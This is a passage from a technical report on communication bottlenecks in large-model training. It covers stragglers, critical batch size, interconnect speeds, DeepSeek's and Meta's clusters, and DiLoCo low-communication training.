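This is good evidence that large models can tolerate a delay of one step, but longer delays are harder. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) found that the harm from delay grows with model size and pipeline depth, and in some designs a deeper pipeline means a longer delay. A one-step delay can hide an exchange only if the exchange takes no longer than a step. To hide 28 minutes of sending behind 6-second steps, the chips would have to use gradients about 270 steps old.

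Long delays have also caused trouble in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored answers that it generates itself. In *GAC* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned steadily on maths problems without a delay, but training collapsed after about 220 steps with a delay of 8 steps, and after about 130 with a delay of 32. *DORA* (2026) limited the delay to three steps and reported almost no loss of quality. Part of its evidence is weak, because it grouped problems by pass rate before comparing the pass rates of fresh and stale answers, which would hide much of any difference.

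### One slow chip delays the rest

Synchronous training runs at the speed of its slowest chip. If each of 16,384 chips had a 1-in-10,000 chance of stalling in a given step, at least one would stall in 81% of steps, and all the others would have to wait for it.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured how much slow workers, or stragglers, delayed training on a ByteDance cluster. They analysed 3,079 training jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each job would have taken if comparable operations had all run at the same speed. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. In the worst cases, they wasted 45% of a job's computing resources.

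Broken hardware caused few of these delays. More often, one pipeline stage had more work than the others, some microbatches contained longer sequences, or the software paused to free memory. Larger jobs were not delayed more than smaller ones. Slow arithmetic caused delays more often than slow communication did, but ByteDance had built its network with spare capacity.

*Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) traced training delays of 32% in another cluster to uneven use of CPUs and bandwidth, even though the GPUs were identical. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) found that in small jobs the same GPU tended to be the slowest from one run to the next. Lin and colleagues say that few developers ignore updates from slow workers, for fear of making the model less accurate.

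### How large a batch can get

With a larger batch, the chips do more arithmetic per exchange, so slow links matter less. But batches can't usefully grow without limit, because each one estimates the gradient, and once that estimate is fairly accurate, more text hardly improves it.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use two formulas for the cost of reaching a given loss with a batch of size b:

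- tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + b ÷ critical batch size)
- steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ b)

| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Tokens ÷ minimum | Steps ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 17 | 1.06 |

Quadrupling the batch size from its critical value takes 2.5 times as much arithmetic and reduces the number of steps by only 38%. Each step needs a gradient exchange, so the number of exchanges cannot fall below the minimum number of steps.

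Bergsma and colleagues fitted these formulas to hundreds of training runs. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and did not depend on the size of the model. Four times as much data allows a batch twice as large, so the run still needs twice as many steps. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, found that the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57. For 15 trillion tokens, his formula gives about 19 million tokens per batch, but this extrapolates far beyond the runs he fitted.

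The limit also changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved versions of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, at different batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. This limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. When they started training the 1-billion-parameter model with small batches and doubled the batch size twice, the model reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

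Newer optimisers allow larger batches. For *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA. Models trained with the optimisers Muon and SOAP largely kept their quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while those trained with AdamW got worse. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) had already found that Muon's advantage over AdamW persists at very large batch sizes. Some scores still fell. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon dropped from 58.2 to 55.6 on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test when the batch size rose from 25 million to 75 million tokens.

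Sparse models may tolerate large batches partly because each expert sees only some of the tokens. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert receives about 3% of the batch, so the parts that process every token limit the batch size. But at 60 Mbit/s per chip, even a batch of 100 million tokens would be enough for fewer than three copies of the 405B model.

### Data parallelism over a home connection

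Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take with plain data parallelism over home connections. It assumes 671 billion parameters, about 235,000 steps, one 60 Mbit/s connection per copy of the model, and gradients stored as 32-bit numbers. Sending and receiving the gradients takes about 8 days per step, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

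An exchange takes 8 days here, compared with 28 minutes in the 405B example, because the whole copy shares one connection instead of having 128, each gradient takes up twice as many bytes, and the model is 1.7 times as large. The estimate leaves out arithmetic time. Using 16-bit gradients would halve the total, and finishing in 100 days would require almost 20,000 times less traffic.

### How far synchronous training can grow

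Even the links in data centers may eventually limit the size of training runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on servers of eight H100s connected by InfiniBand, and searched for the fastest combination of parallelism methods at each scale. For models without experts, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain, their threshold for a serious decline, at around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run within three months.

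Utilisation falls because clusters grow faster than the arithmetic in each step. The simulation assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times the arithmetic, and a hundred times as many chips to finish in three months. With the same batch size, the arithmetic in each step grows only tenfold, so each chip has a tenth as much to compute per step, while its communication does not shrink as fast.

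The higher limit is a latency wall, and a short calculation gives its approximate position:

1. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 matrix products one after another in each step, counting both passes.
2. Each product takes at least 9 microseconds, including the delay on the network, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, that makes 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
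4. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with about 430 trillion parameters. The 6PD rule then gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

These limits are rough. In this calculation, the wall moves with the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch allows four times as much compute. Sparse models lower the limit unless they also allow much larger batches. The simulation is also optimistic because it ignores hardware failures and assumes that routers spread tokens evenly. Epoch AI separately estimated that the wall lies between 2 × 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³² FLOP for a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens. The larger batches did not move the wall much further because this estimate assumed delays of up to 400 microseconds per layer, compared with 36 in the calculation above.

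Training runs have grown at close to the rate originally forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* forecast that runs would reach the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, up from roughly 5 × 10²⁵ in 2024. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and at fivefold growth per year, runs would reach the limit in late 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, one of the largest data centers, could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, around a ninth of the limit.

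The effect of newer hardware is less clear. Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs with NVLink, up from 8, and each GPU has twice the network bandwidth that the simulation assumed for an H100. Both changes should raise the bandwidth limit, but the GPUs also compute more than twice as fast, which lowers it. In the original simulation, the H100 had a lower limit than the older A100 for this reason.

Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024), in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, worked out how 1.67 million of these GPUs, split between the two US coasts, could train a model with about 100 trillion parameters. In a model without experts, the backward pass through a layer takes 266 milliseconds and the slowest stage of the gradient exchange takes 98 milliseconds, so the exchange can run while the chips compute. In a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, the backward pass takes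 90 milliseconds and the slowest stage takes 112, so the chips have to wait. Both backward-pass times assume ideal chips, and slower arithmetic would leave more time for the exchange.

The design needs less network bandwidth because it allows four years for training. But filling its 134-stage pipeline with 134 sequences in each of the 696 copies of the model would take about 3 billion tokens per batch, 30 times the largest batch that Khona and colleagues tested.

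Measurements of the critical batch size have changed the forecast most. The original simulation assumed that batch size grows with the cube root of model size, and so with the cube root of the amount of training data. When Epoch AI replaced that exponent of one third with a measured value of 0.47, the point where utilisation starts to fall moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Later results from Bergsma and colleagues support the higher exponent, which makes the higher limit more plausible. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach that limit around the end of 2030. Power and chip supply may slow growth before then, since Epoch AI estimated that they would allow runs of only about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

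## Why datacenter accelerators have the links and consumer cards do not

A datacenter accelerator exchanges data with the other chips in its rack about a tenth as fast as it reads its own memory, and with the rest of the data center even more slowly. A consumer card in a home has no scale-up link and can reach distant chips only through the owner's internet connection.

### Current link speeds

This table gives speeds per chip in gigabytes per second. Link speeds count one direction, while memory speeds count reads and writes together.

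| Chip | Memory | Scale-up link | Scale-out network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 3,350 | 450 | 50 |
| Nvidia GB300 (2025) | 8,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 19,200 | 1,500 | 225 |
| AMD MI455X (announced figures) | 19,600 | 1,800 | 300 |
| Google TPU 8t (2026) | 6,528 | about 1,200 | about 44 |
| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | 4,900 | about 1,280 | – |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer card, in a home | 1,792 | none (64 over PCIe) | 0.0075 |

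The 0.0075 GB/s in the last row is a 60 Mbit/s upload. NVLink 5, the GB300's scale-up link, is 120,000 times as fast. PCIe is the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a computer. A full-width slot carries 64 GB/s each way with version 5 and 128 GB/s with version 6, which Nvidia's newest datacenter chips use.

Several of these figures needed converting. NVIDIA's figure of 3 TB/s for Rubin's NVLink counts both directions, so the table halves it. The table also halves the GB300 figures, which come from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* puts the new TPU's links at 19.2 terabits per second, or 2,400 GB/s, double those of the previous chip. Google's figure for the previous chip counts both directions, so the table assumes the new one does too and halves it. For the scale-out network, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta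 and Mugazambi, 2026) gives a total of 47 petabits per second for about 134,000 chips, which is 44 GB/s per chip, or twice as much if the total counts only traffic from one half of the network to the other.

Even Nvidia has trouble making links this fast. When it launched Rubin in January 2026, it promised 1,800 GB/s each way over NVLink and 22,000 GB/s from memory. It has since lowered both targets, as Amir (2026) reported in October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

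Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than bandwidth. Rubin has 3.3 times the NVLink bandwidth of the H100, but about 4 times the 16-bit arithmetic speed and almost 9 times the 8-bit speed. Developers who move to 8-bit arithmetic therefore have less computing time to overlap with each data exchange, so the exchange is more likely to delay training unless they also send the data in fewer bits.

### What makes a fast link expensive

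Inside a chip, data travels over thousands of short wires side by side. A chip has room for far fewer connections to the outside, so special circuits pack the data into a few very fast streams, and matching circuits at the other end unpack them. NVLink 5 carries 200 gigabits per second on each pair of wires, so it needs 36 pairs to send 900 GB/s and another 36 to receive at the same rate. The circuits take up space near the edge of the chip, where the memory connections also have to go.

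The signal then has to be readable when it reaches the far end of the link. Hot Chips' *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a tutorial organised by AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, compares the options for carrying it at 200 gigabits per second. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Medium | Reach | Energy per bit | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copper | about 1 m | 5 pJ | scale-up links |
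| Copper with chips that restore the signal | under 5 m | 23 pJ | within a rack and to the next one |
| Optics built into the chip package | 30 to 50 m | 5 to 10 pJ | little used in 2025 |
| Separate optical transceivers | 1 km or more | the most | between distant switches |

Plain copper is also the cheapest and most reliable of these, and separate transceivers cost the most. But copper's reach shrinks as the bit rate rises. Engineers can use more wires instead of faster ones, which requires larger connectors and thicker cable bundles.

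At these speeds, a few picojoules per bit add up to kilowatts per rack. In a rack with switches, each bit travels over one cable to the switch and another from it. At 900 GB/s, plain copper would use about 72 watts per GPU, or 5 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs. Copper with signal-restoring chips would use 24 kW per rack. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that optical links would have added about 20 kW to a rack that draws 120 kW. Optics inside the chip package could use less power, and Nvidia now uses them in its newest Ethernet switches, though not in Rubin's NVLink.

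Switches are the other large expense. Without them, each GPU in an eight-GPU server must divide its bandwidth among direct links to the other seven. NVIDIA acknowledges that such a server would cost less than its H100 servers, which each have four switch chips.

In the scale-out network, the cost per GPU rises with the size of the cluster because larger clusters need more layers of switches. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe Meta's newest switch, which has 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second and needs liquid cooling. One switch can connect 128 GPUs, using one switch port per GPU. Two layers can connect 8,192 GPUs at full speed with three ports per GPU, and three layers can connect about 524,000 with five. Operators often save money by giving the upper layers less capacity than all the GPUs together could use.

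### Why 72 chips share a rack

Nvidia's current racks hold 72 GPUs because of the switches and the copper cabling. Each Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLink connections, and each switch chip has 72 ports. With 18 switch chips, every GPU connects once to every chip, so data passes through only one chip to reach any other GPU. A 73rd GPU would require a second layer of switches.

The GPUs must also sit close enough together for plain copper cables to connect them. At 72 wire pairs per GPU, the rack needs 5,184 pairs. The rack contains about 5,000 cables totalling two miles, so the average cable is about 60 centimetres long. Packing the chips this tightly concentrates their heat, which is one reason these racks need liquid cooling.

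AMD has also chosen 72 GPUs per rack. According to Sunkad and Baldonado, Meta's current accelerator, the MTIA 300, sends 800 GB/s through an Ethernet switch, and Meta plans a later design with 72 accelerators per rack. Scale-up links therefore do not depend on Nvidia's technology, although they still need the same short cables and large switches.

Google connects its training chips without a central switch. Each TPU links directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. The links are copper inside the rack and optical between racks. Google can join 9,600 TPU 8t chips in one scale-up network this way.

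The drawback is that data for a distant chip must pass through many others. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Long routes hardly matter for a ring all-reduce, where chips send only to their neighbours, but they slow the all-to-all exchanges of mixture-of-experts models. For the TPU 8i, which mainly runs finished models, Google chose a layout that cuts the longest route to seven hops.

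### What consumer cards lack

The RTX 3090, released in 2020, was Nvidia's last GeForce consumer card with NVLink, which joined two cards at about 56 GB/s each way. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told journalists in 2022 that the company had removed NVLink from the next generation to make room for more AI processing. NVLink circuits do take up chip area, and few buyers of gaming cards would use them.

Other limits come from Nvidia's choices about what to sell. Its standard driver for the RTX 4090 blocks direct transfers between cards over PCIe, so data has to go through the computer's main memory. In 2024 the company tiny corp published a modified driver that allows direct transfers, which showed that the hardware supports them. Nvidia's license also forbids using GeForce drivers in data centers, except for blockchain processing.

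The amount of memory on a card is also partly a product decision. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough to train about 2 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, while Rubin has 288 GB of a more expensive kind, stacked beside the processor. But Nvidia also sells the RTX 5090's chip design in a professional card, the RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of the same type of memory as the RTX 5090 and costs several times as much.

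Within one computer, the lack of NVLink matters less than one might expect from the table, because consumer cards also compute more slowly. The RTX 5090 peaks at about 210 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit training arithmetic, a fifth of the H100's peak. Suppose eight RTX 5090s used tensor parallelism for a layer 8,192 numbers wide, computing at 40% of their peak. If they could send data directly to each other at full PCIe speed, they would spend 4.0 times as long computing as sending data. For eight H100s with NVLink, the ratio is 5.9. However, few home computers have eight full-width slots, and eight cards would have only enough memory to train a model with about 16 billion parameters.

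Bandwidth drops much further when the cards are in different homes. A PCIe slot is about 8,500 times as fast as a 60 Mbit/s upload, so adding NVLink to consumer cards would not help with training over the internet.

### A cluster built without NVLink

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, tested how much a developer can save by leaving out fast links. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes its cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 PCIe cards. These are datacenter chips with 40 GB of memory each, but DeepSeek initially installed them without NVLink. Each server had eight cards and a single 200-gigabit network adapter, which provides 25 GB/s per server, or about 3 GB/s per GPU. Nvidia's own A100 servers have NVLink and one such adapter for every GPU.

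DeepSeek wrote its own software for the all-reduce:

1. Each GPU copies its gradients to the server's main memory.
2. The CPU adds up the eight sets.
3. The servers combine their totals over the network.
4. Each server copies the result back to its GPUs.

In step 1, each GPU sends its gradients over PCIe once. In a ring, it would send almost twice as much, and transfers between cards would compete for the same PCIe connections. The CPU also adds the gradients, so the GPUs can keep computing.

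DeepSeek reported that the cluster cost half as much as one made of Nvidia's servers and used 40% less energy. The PCIe cards multiplied matrices at about 83% of the speed of the A100s in those servers. When the slower links did not limit performance, DeepSeek therefore got about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Part of the saving came from needing far fewer network switches, because each server had one network adapter instead of eight.

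The earlier formula for data parallelism shows which jobs suit such a cluster. If each A100 performs 125 trillion FLOP per second, a server spends as long computing as sending when it processes about 27,000 tokens per step. A job on 64 servers then needs a batch of 1.7 million tokens, which is normal for a language model. A job on all 1,250 servers would need 33 million. But a server's eight cards together hold only 320 GB, enough to train a model with about 20 billion parameters. Larger models need pipelines or sharding across servers.

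When DeepSeek turned to large language models, it added NVLink bridges between pairs of cards because tensor parallelism over PCIe was too slow. Fire-Flyer is therefore good evidence that data parallelism can work without NVLink, but weaker evidence that frontier models can be trained without it. DeepSeek used chips with NVLink for the largest model it trained that year.

### DeepSeek-V3 on chips with slower links

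DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. An H800 does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as an H100, but its NVLink carries only 200 GB/s each way, compared with 450 GB/s on the H100. Each GPU also had a 50 GB/s InfiniBand connection.

The H800's slower NVLink would have made tensor parallelism inefficient. DeepSeek-V3's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, and each token uses about as many parameters per layer as it would in a dense model of that width. According to the tensor-parallelism formula, eight H100s sharing a layer would spend 19% as long sending data as computing. Eight H800s would spend 43% as long, and they could overlap little of that communication with computation.

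DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism by using many small experts. Each has about 44 million parameters, or 88 MB in 16-bit numbers, and fits easily on one GPU. According to Hot Chips, this design keeps matrix products inside a GPU, where they have access to its memory, which is far faster than NVLink. DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts of each stage over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so each GPU stored only about 640 million expert parameters.

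This moved much of the traffic to InfiniBand, which is slower still. Each token goes to eight of 256 experts. If all eight copies crossed the network between servers, sending them would take about 1.7 times as long as the experts' arithmetic at 400 trillion FLOP per second. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways in which the company dealt with this:

- The router may choose experts in at most four servers for each token. The token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs there.
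- The GPUs send tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halves that part of the traffic. Results return in 16 bits.
- A schedule called DualPipe feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends. Each GPU can then compute on one microbatch while it exchanges tokens for another.

DeepSeek reported that computing and communicating between servers took about the same amount of time, and that DualPipe hid almost all of the communication. To do this, each GPU had to keep two copies of its parameters and set aside 20 of its 132 processing units, or 15%, to manage the traffic. DeepSeek's engineers also had to write low-level code specifically for this hardware.

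DeepSeek's pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s. By the 6PD rule, utilisation was about 35% of the 16-bit peak, similar to what Ai2 reached on B300s with full-speed NVLink. The comparison somewhat favours the H800s, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in faster 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimated that all the training, including later stages, cost 5.6 million dollars at a rent of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, excluding earlier experiments and staff. DeepSeek did not repeat the run on H100s, so nobody knows how much time their faster links would have saved.

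Cutting NVLink speed by more than half therefore did not prevent efficient training of a frontier model. But the H800s' NVLink was still about 27,000 times as fast as a 60 Mbit/s upload, and their InfiniBand connections were about 6,700 times as fast. The run shows that developers can design a model around weaker links inside a data center, but it provides little evidence about training over connections thousands of times slower.

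### Joining buildings with dedicated fiber

Companies whose clusters have outgrown a single building have mostly laid more fiber. Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a well-documented example. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that it has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings and that Meta used its first phase to train its Muse models. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs working in lockstep. Epoch AI estimates that its current computing power equals that of 536,000 H100s. The chips are spread across ordinary data centers, leased buildings and weatherproof tents.

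@Scale's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2026), by two members of Meta's network investments team, describes how Meta connected them. The project needs 2.1 million kilometres of fiber, in a business park where several other large companies are also building. Workers dug trenches 14 to 20 feet deep along almost every road and laid 36 conduits, each six inches wide. A single path can carry more than 200,000 fibers. The crews pull cables up to 26,000 feet (about 8 kilometres) long in one piece, because joints weaken the signal and there was no room for them. Permission to dig was the hardest thing to get, so Meta secured it for all 36 conduits at once and left some empty for later.

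Distance adds little delay at this scale. Light takes about 25 microseconds to travel 5 kilometres through fiber. That is much longer than the delay over a scale-up link, which is a microsecond or less, but very short compared with a training step that lasts seconds.

Bandwidth is scarcer between buildings than within them. Each GPU in Meta's GB200 racks has 800 gigabits per second of network capacity, or 100 GB/s. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports that a building's internal network typically has 4.5 times the capacity of the links leading out of it. If every GPU sent data to other buildings at once, each would get about 22 GB/s. At that speed, each chip in the 405B example would take 0.6 seconds to send the 12.7 GB required for the gradient exchange, about a tenth of the time spent on the step's arithmetic. Data parallelism can therefore run across buildings with little waiting.

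Failures are a more serious problem when so many chips run in lockstep. During the Muse Wonder runs, Lee and colleagues recorded one interruption about every 47,000 GPU-hours, and later fixes raised the interval to 54,000. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 32 minutes, and a job on a million GPUs about every 3 minutes. Meta still kept its pre-training runs productive more than 85% of the time.

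Meta's links between regions carry 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair, far more than data parallelism strictly needs. If two buildings each added up their own gradients first, they would have to send each other only one combined set. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that is 810 GB each way, which 33 links of 800 gigabits per second could carry in a quarter of a second. The extra capacity probably lets Meta run many jobs at once and place them with little regard for which building the chips are in. A developer willing to arrange training around the slow links could connect sites with much less fiber, and even less if the sites exchanged results only occasionally.

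## Synchronising less often

In ordinary data parallelism, the copies of a model combine their gradients after every step. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, lets each copy train alone for tens or hundreds of steps between synchronisations. Each copy runs on its own group of chips, called a learner. The chips within a learner still need fast links, but the learners can be in different data centres with much slower links between them.

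The method grew out of federated learning, in which devices such as phones train a shared model without handing over their private data.

### How DiLoCo works

One round of training goes as follows:

1. All learners start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each learner takes H local steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW. The learners' weights gradually drift apart.
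3. Each learner subtracts its new weights from θ. The difference is its outer gradient. An all-reduce then gives every learner the average outer gradient, Δ.
4. An outer optimiser uses Δ to update θ, and every learner continues from the result.

If the M learners have weights θ₁ to θ_M after their local steps, then

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from θ, which amounts to averaging the learners' weights. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which also takes earlier rounds into account. It keeps a running total v, and in each round computes

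- new v = μ × v + Δ
- new θ = θ − η × (Δ + μ × new v)

Here μ sets how much of the earlier rounds carries over, and the outer learning rate η scales the update. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) settled on μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7 in *DiLoCo*.

Suppose two learners share a single weight that starts at 10. After the local steps, one learner has 8 and the other has 9, so the outer gradients are 2 and 1, and Δ is 1.5. Plain averaging would give 8.5. With Nesterov momentum, v becomes 1.5 and the weight falls by 0.7 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5) = 2.0, to 8.0. If Δ is 1.5 again in the next round, v grows to 2.85 and the weight falls by 2.8. Momentum makes updates larger when successive outer gradients point the same way and smaller when they point in opposite directions.

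An outer gradient adds up many local steps, so it is generally not the gradient of any function, as Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. This leaves DiLoCo without a complete theoretical basis, and the case for it therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Less traffic on average, but the same peak

Each exchange moves as much data as the all-reduce in ordinary data parallelism, but it happens only once every H steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of H. Peak traffic stays the same, because the whole outer gradient has to cross the network at once while the chips wait.

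In the earlier example of a 405-billion-parameter model, each chip computes for 6.2 seconds per step and sends 12.7 GB per exchange, which takes 28 minutes at 60 Mbit/s. If the copies exchanged gradients after every step, the chips would spend 0.4% of their time computing. With H = 100, they would compute for 10 minutes and then wait for 28, so the share would rise to 27%. With H = 500, they would compute for 52 minutes between exchanges, and the share would rise to 65%.

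Charles and colleagues simulated how fast the links between data centers must be for the chips to spend half of their time computing:

| Model | Time per step | Data parallelism | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 0.8 s | 105 Gbit/s | 16 Gbit/s | 1.4 Gbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s |
| Llama 3 405B | 26 s | 127 Gbit/s | 19 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s | 0.7 Gbit/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 s | 324 Gbit/s | 49 Gbit/s | 4.3 Gbit/s | 1.7 Gbit/s |

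The required speed falls by somewhat less than a factor of H. In ordinary data parallelism, the chips can overlap part of every exchange with that step's backward pass. With H = 100, they can overlap the exchange with only one backward pass in every hundred.

### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model for 24,000 steps in the usual way and then for another 64,000 with eight learners that synchronised every 500 steps. They compared the results by perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

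| Method for the last 64,000 steps | Perplexity | Relative time | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, normal batch | 16.23 | 1 | 1 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | 15.30 | 1 | 8 |
| DiLoCo with eight learners | 15.02 | 1 | 8 |
| One copy, 8 times as many steps | 14.72 | 8 | 8 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism with the same compute and 500 times fewer exchanges. But the data-parallel run used a batch of 4.2 million tokens, about the batch size Meta used for the far larger Llama 1. Charles and colleagues later found that data parallelism loses quality quickly as batches grow, so this baseline was probably easy to beat. The last row also shows that eight learners use data less efficiently than one copy that takes all the steps in sequence.

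The method was not very sensitive to how often the learners synchronised. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by only 2.9%. The method also tolerated lost messages. When each learner had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by 2.1%, even though the learners were training on different kinds of text. The choice of outer optimiser mattered more, with plain averaging and Adam doing clearly worse than Nesterov momentum.

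### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced peak traffic by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each. The learners still synchronise each fragment every H steps, but they stagger the fragments. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, they might exchange the first at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so the peak falls by a factor of eight while the average stays the same.

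All the layers keep training between the exchanges they take part in. An alternative is to freeze the layers that will not take part in the next exchange. In a 500-million-parameter model, freezing them raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.21, because the chips still computed with the frozen layers but no longer updated them.

The learners also keep training during an exchange. When the average arrives a few steps later, each learner applies the outer optimiser to the fragment's old shared weights. It then mixes the result with its own current weights, for example half and half, to keep some of what it has learned in the meantime. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays saved little more time in their simulations.

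With these two changes, the chips in the 405B example would hardly ever have to wait for an exchange. The model's 126 layers form 42 fragments. At 60 Mbit/s per chip, each fragment takes 40 seconds to exchange, or about 6.5 training steps, and with H = 500 a new fragment is due only every 12 steps. Each learner would still need 128 chips with fast links between them, and those chips' 60 Mbit/s connections would add up to 7.7 Gbit/s.

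Plain DiLoCo also requires more memory, because each learner stores the last shared weights and the outer momentum. This adds 8 bytes per parameter to the 12 that Douillard and colleagues count for ordinary training. With streaming, the accelerators hold these values only for the fragment in transit, and the rest can stay in the CPU's memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the extra memory on the accelerators is then about 2%.

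In the largest comparison, two learners trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with H = 100 and compressed their outer gradients to 4 bits per number. The model ended with a loss of 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. Of three benchmark scores, two were slightly higher and one was 2.3 points lower. Synchronising less often cut traffic by a factor of 100 and compression cut it by a further factor of 4, so the total fell 400-fold, from 4,418 terabytes to 11. By the paper's estimate, the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with 1,097 hours for data parallelism and 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth.

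### Decoupled DiLoCo

Both methods still require every learner to take part in every exchange, so one failed chip can stop them all. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, April 2026). Its learners never wait for one another. They exchange fragments with a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary CPUs and holds the shared weights.

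The model has 24 fragments, and each is due every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. The synchroniser handles it as follows:

1. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported how many steps they have taken and how many tokens they have processed. In most of the experiments, the quorum was one learner.
2. It waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that slower learners can join in.
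3. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and combines their outer gradients.
4. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to all the learners, which replace their own version and carry on.

The grace window adds no training time as long as the learners still receive the new fragment by the time they need it. They allow two steps for the whole process, which is 10 seconds if a step takes 5. If gathering the quorum takes 1 second and the exchange itself takes 4, the grace window can last up to 5 seconds. The synchroniser makes it somewhat shorter, to be safe.

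Learners that have done more work count for more in the average. The weight of each is

tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Suppose learner A takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens each. Learner B is slow and takes only 12 of these steps. Learner C has lost half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million tokens each. The weights are in the ratio 24 to 12 to 6. B and C have processed the same number of tokens, but C counts for less because its gradients came from smaller, noisier batches.

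The synchroniser also corrects for the shrinkage that averaging causes. The learners' outer gradients are almost perpendicular to one another, so their average is shorter than the individual gradients. Two perpendicular gradients of length 1 have an average of length 0.71, and sixteen have an average of length 0.25. The synchroniser averages the lengths and directions separately, except in the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. With 16 learners, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text benchmarks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on vision benchmarks.

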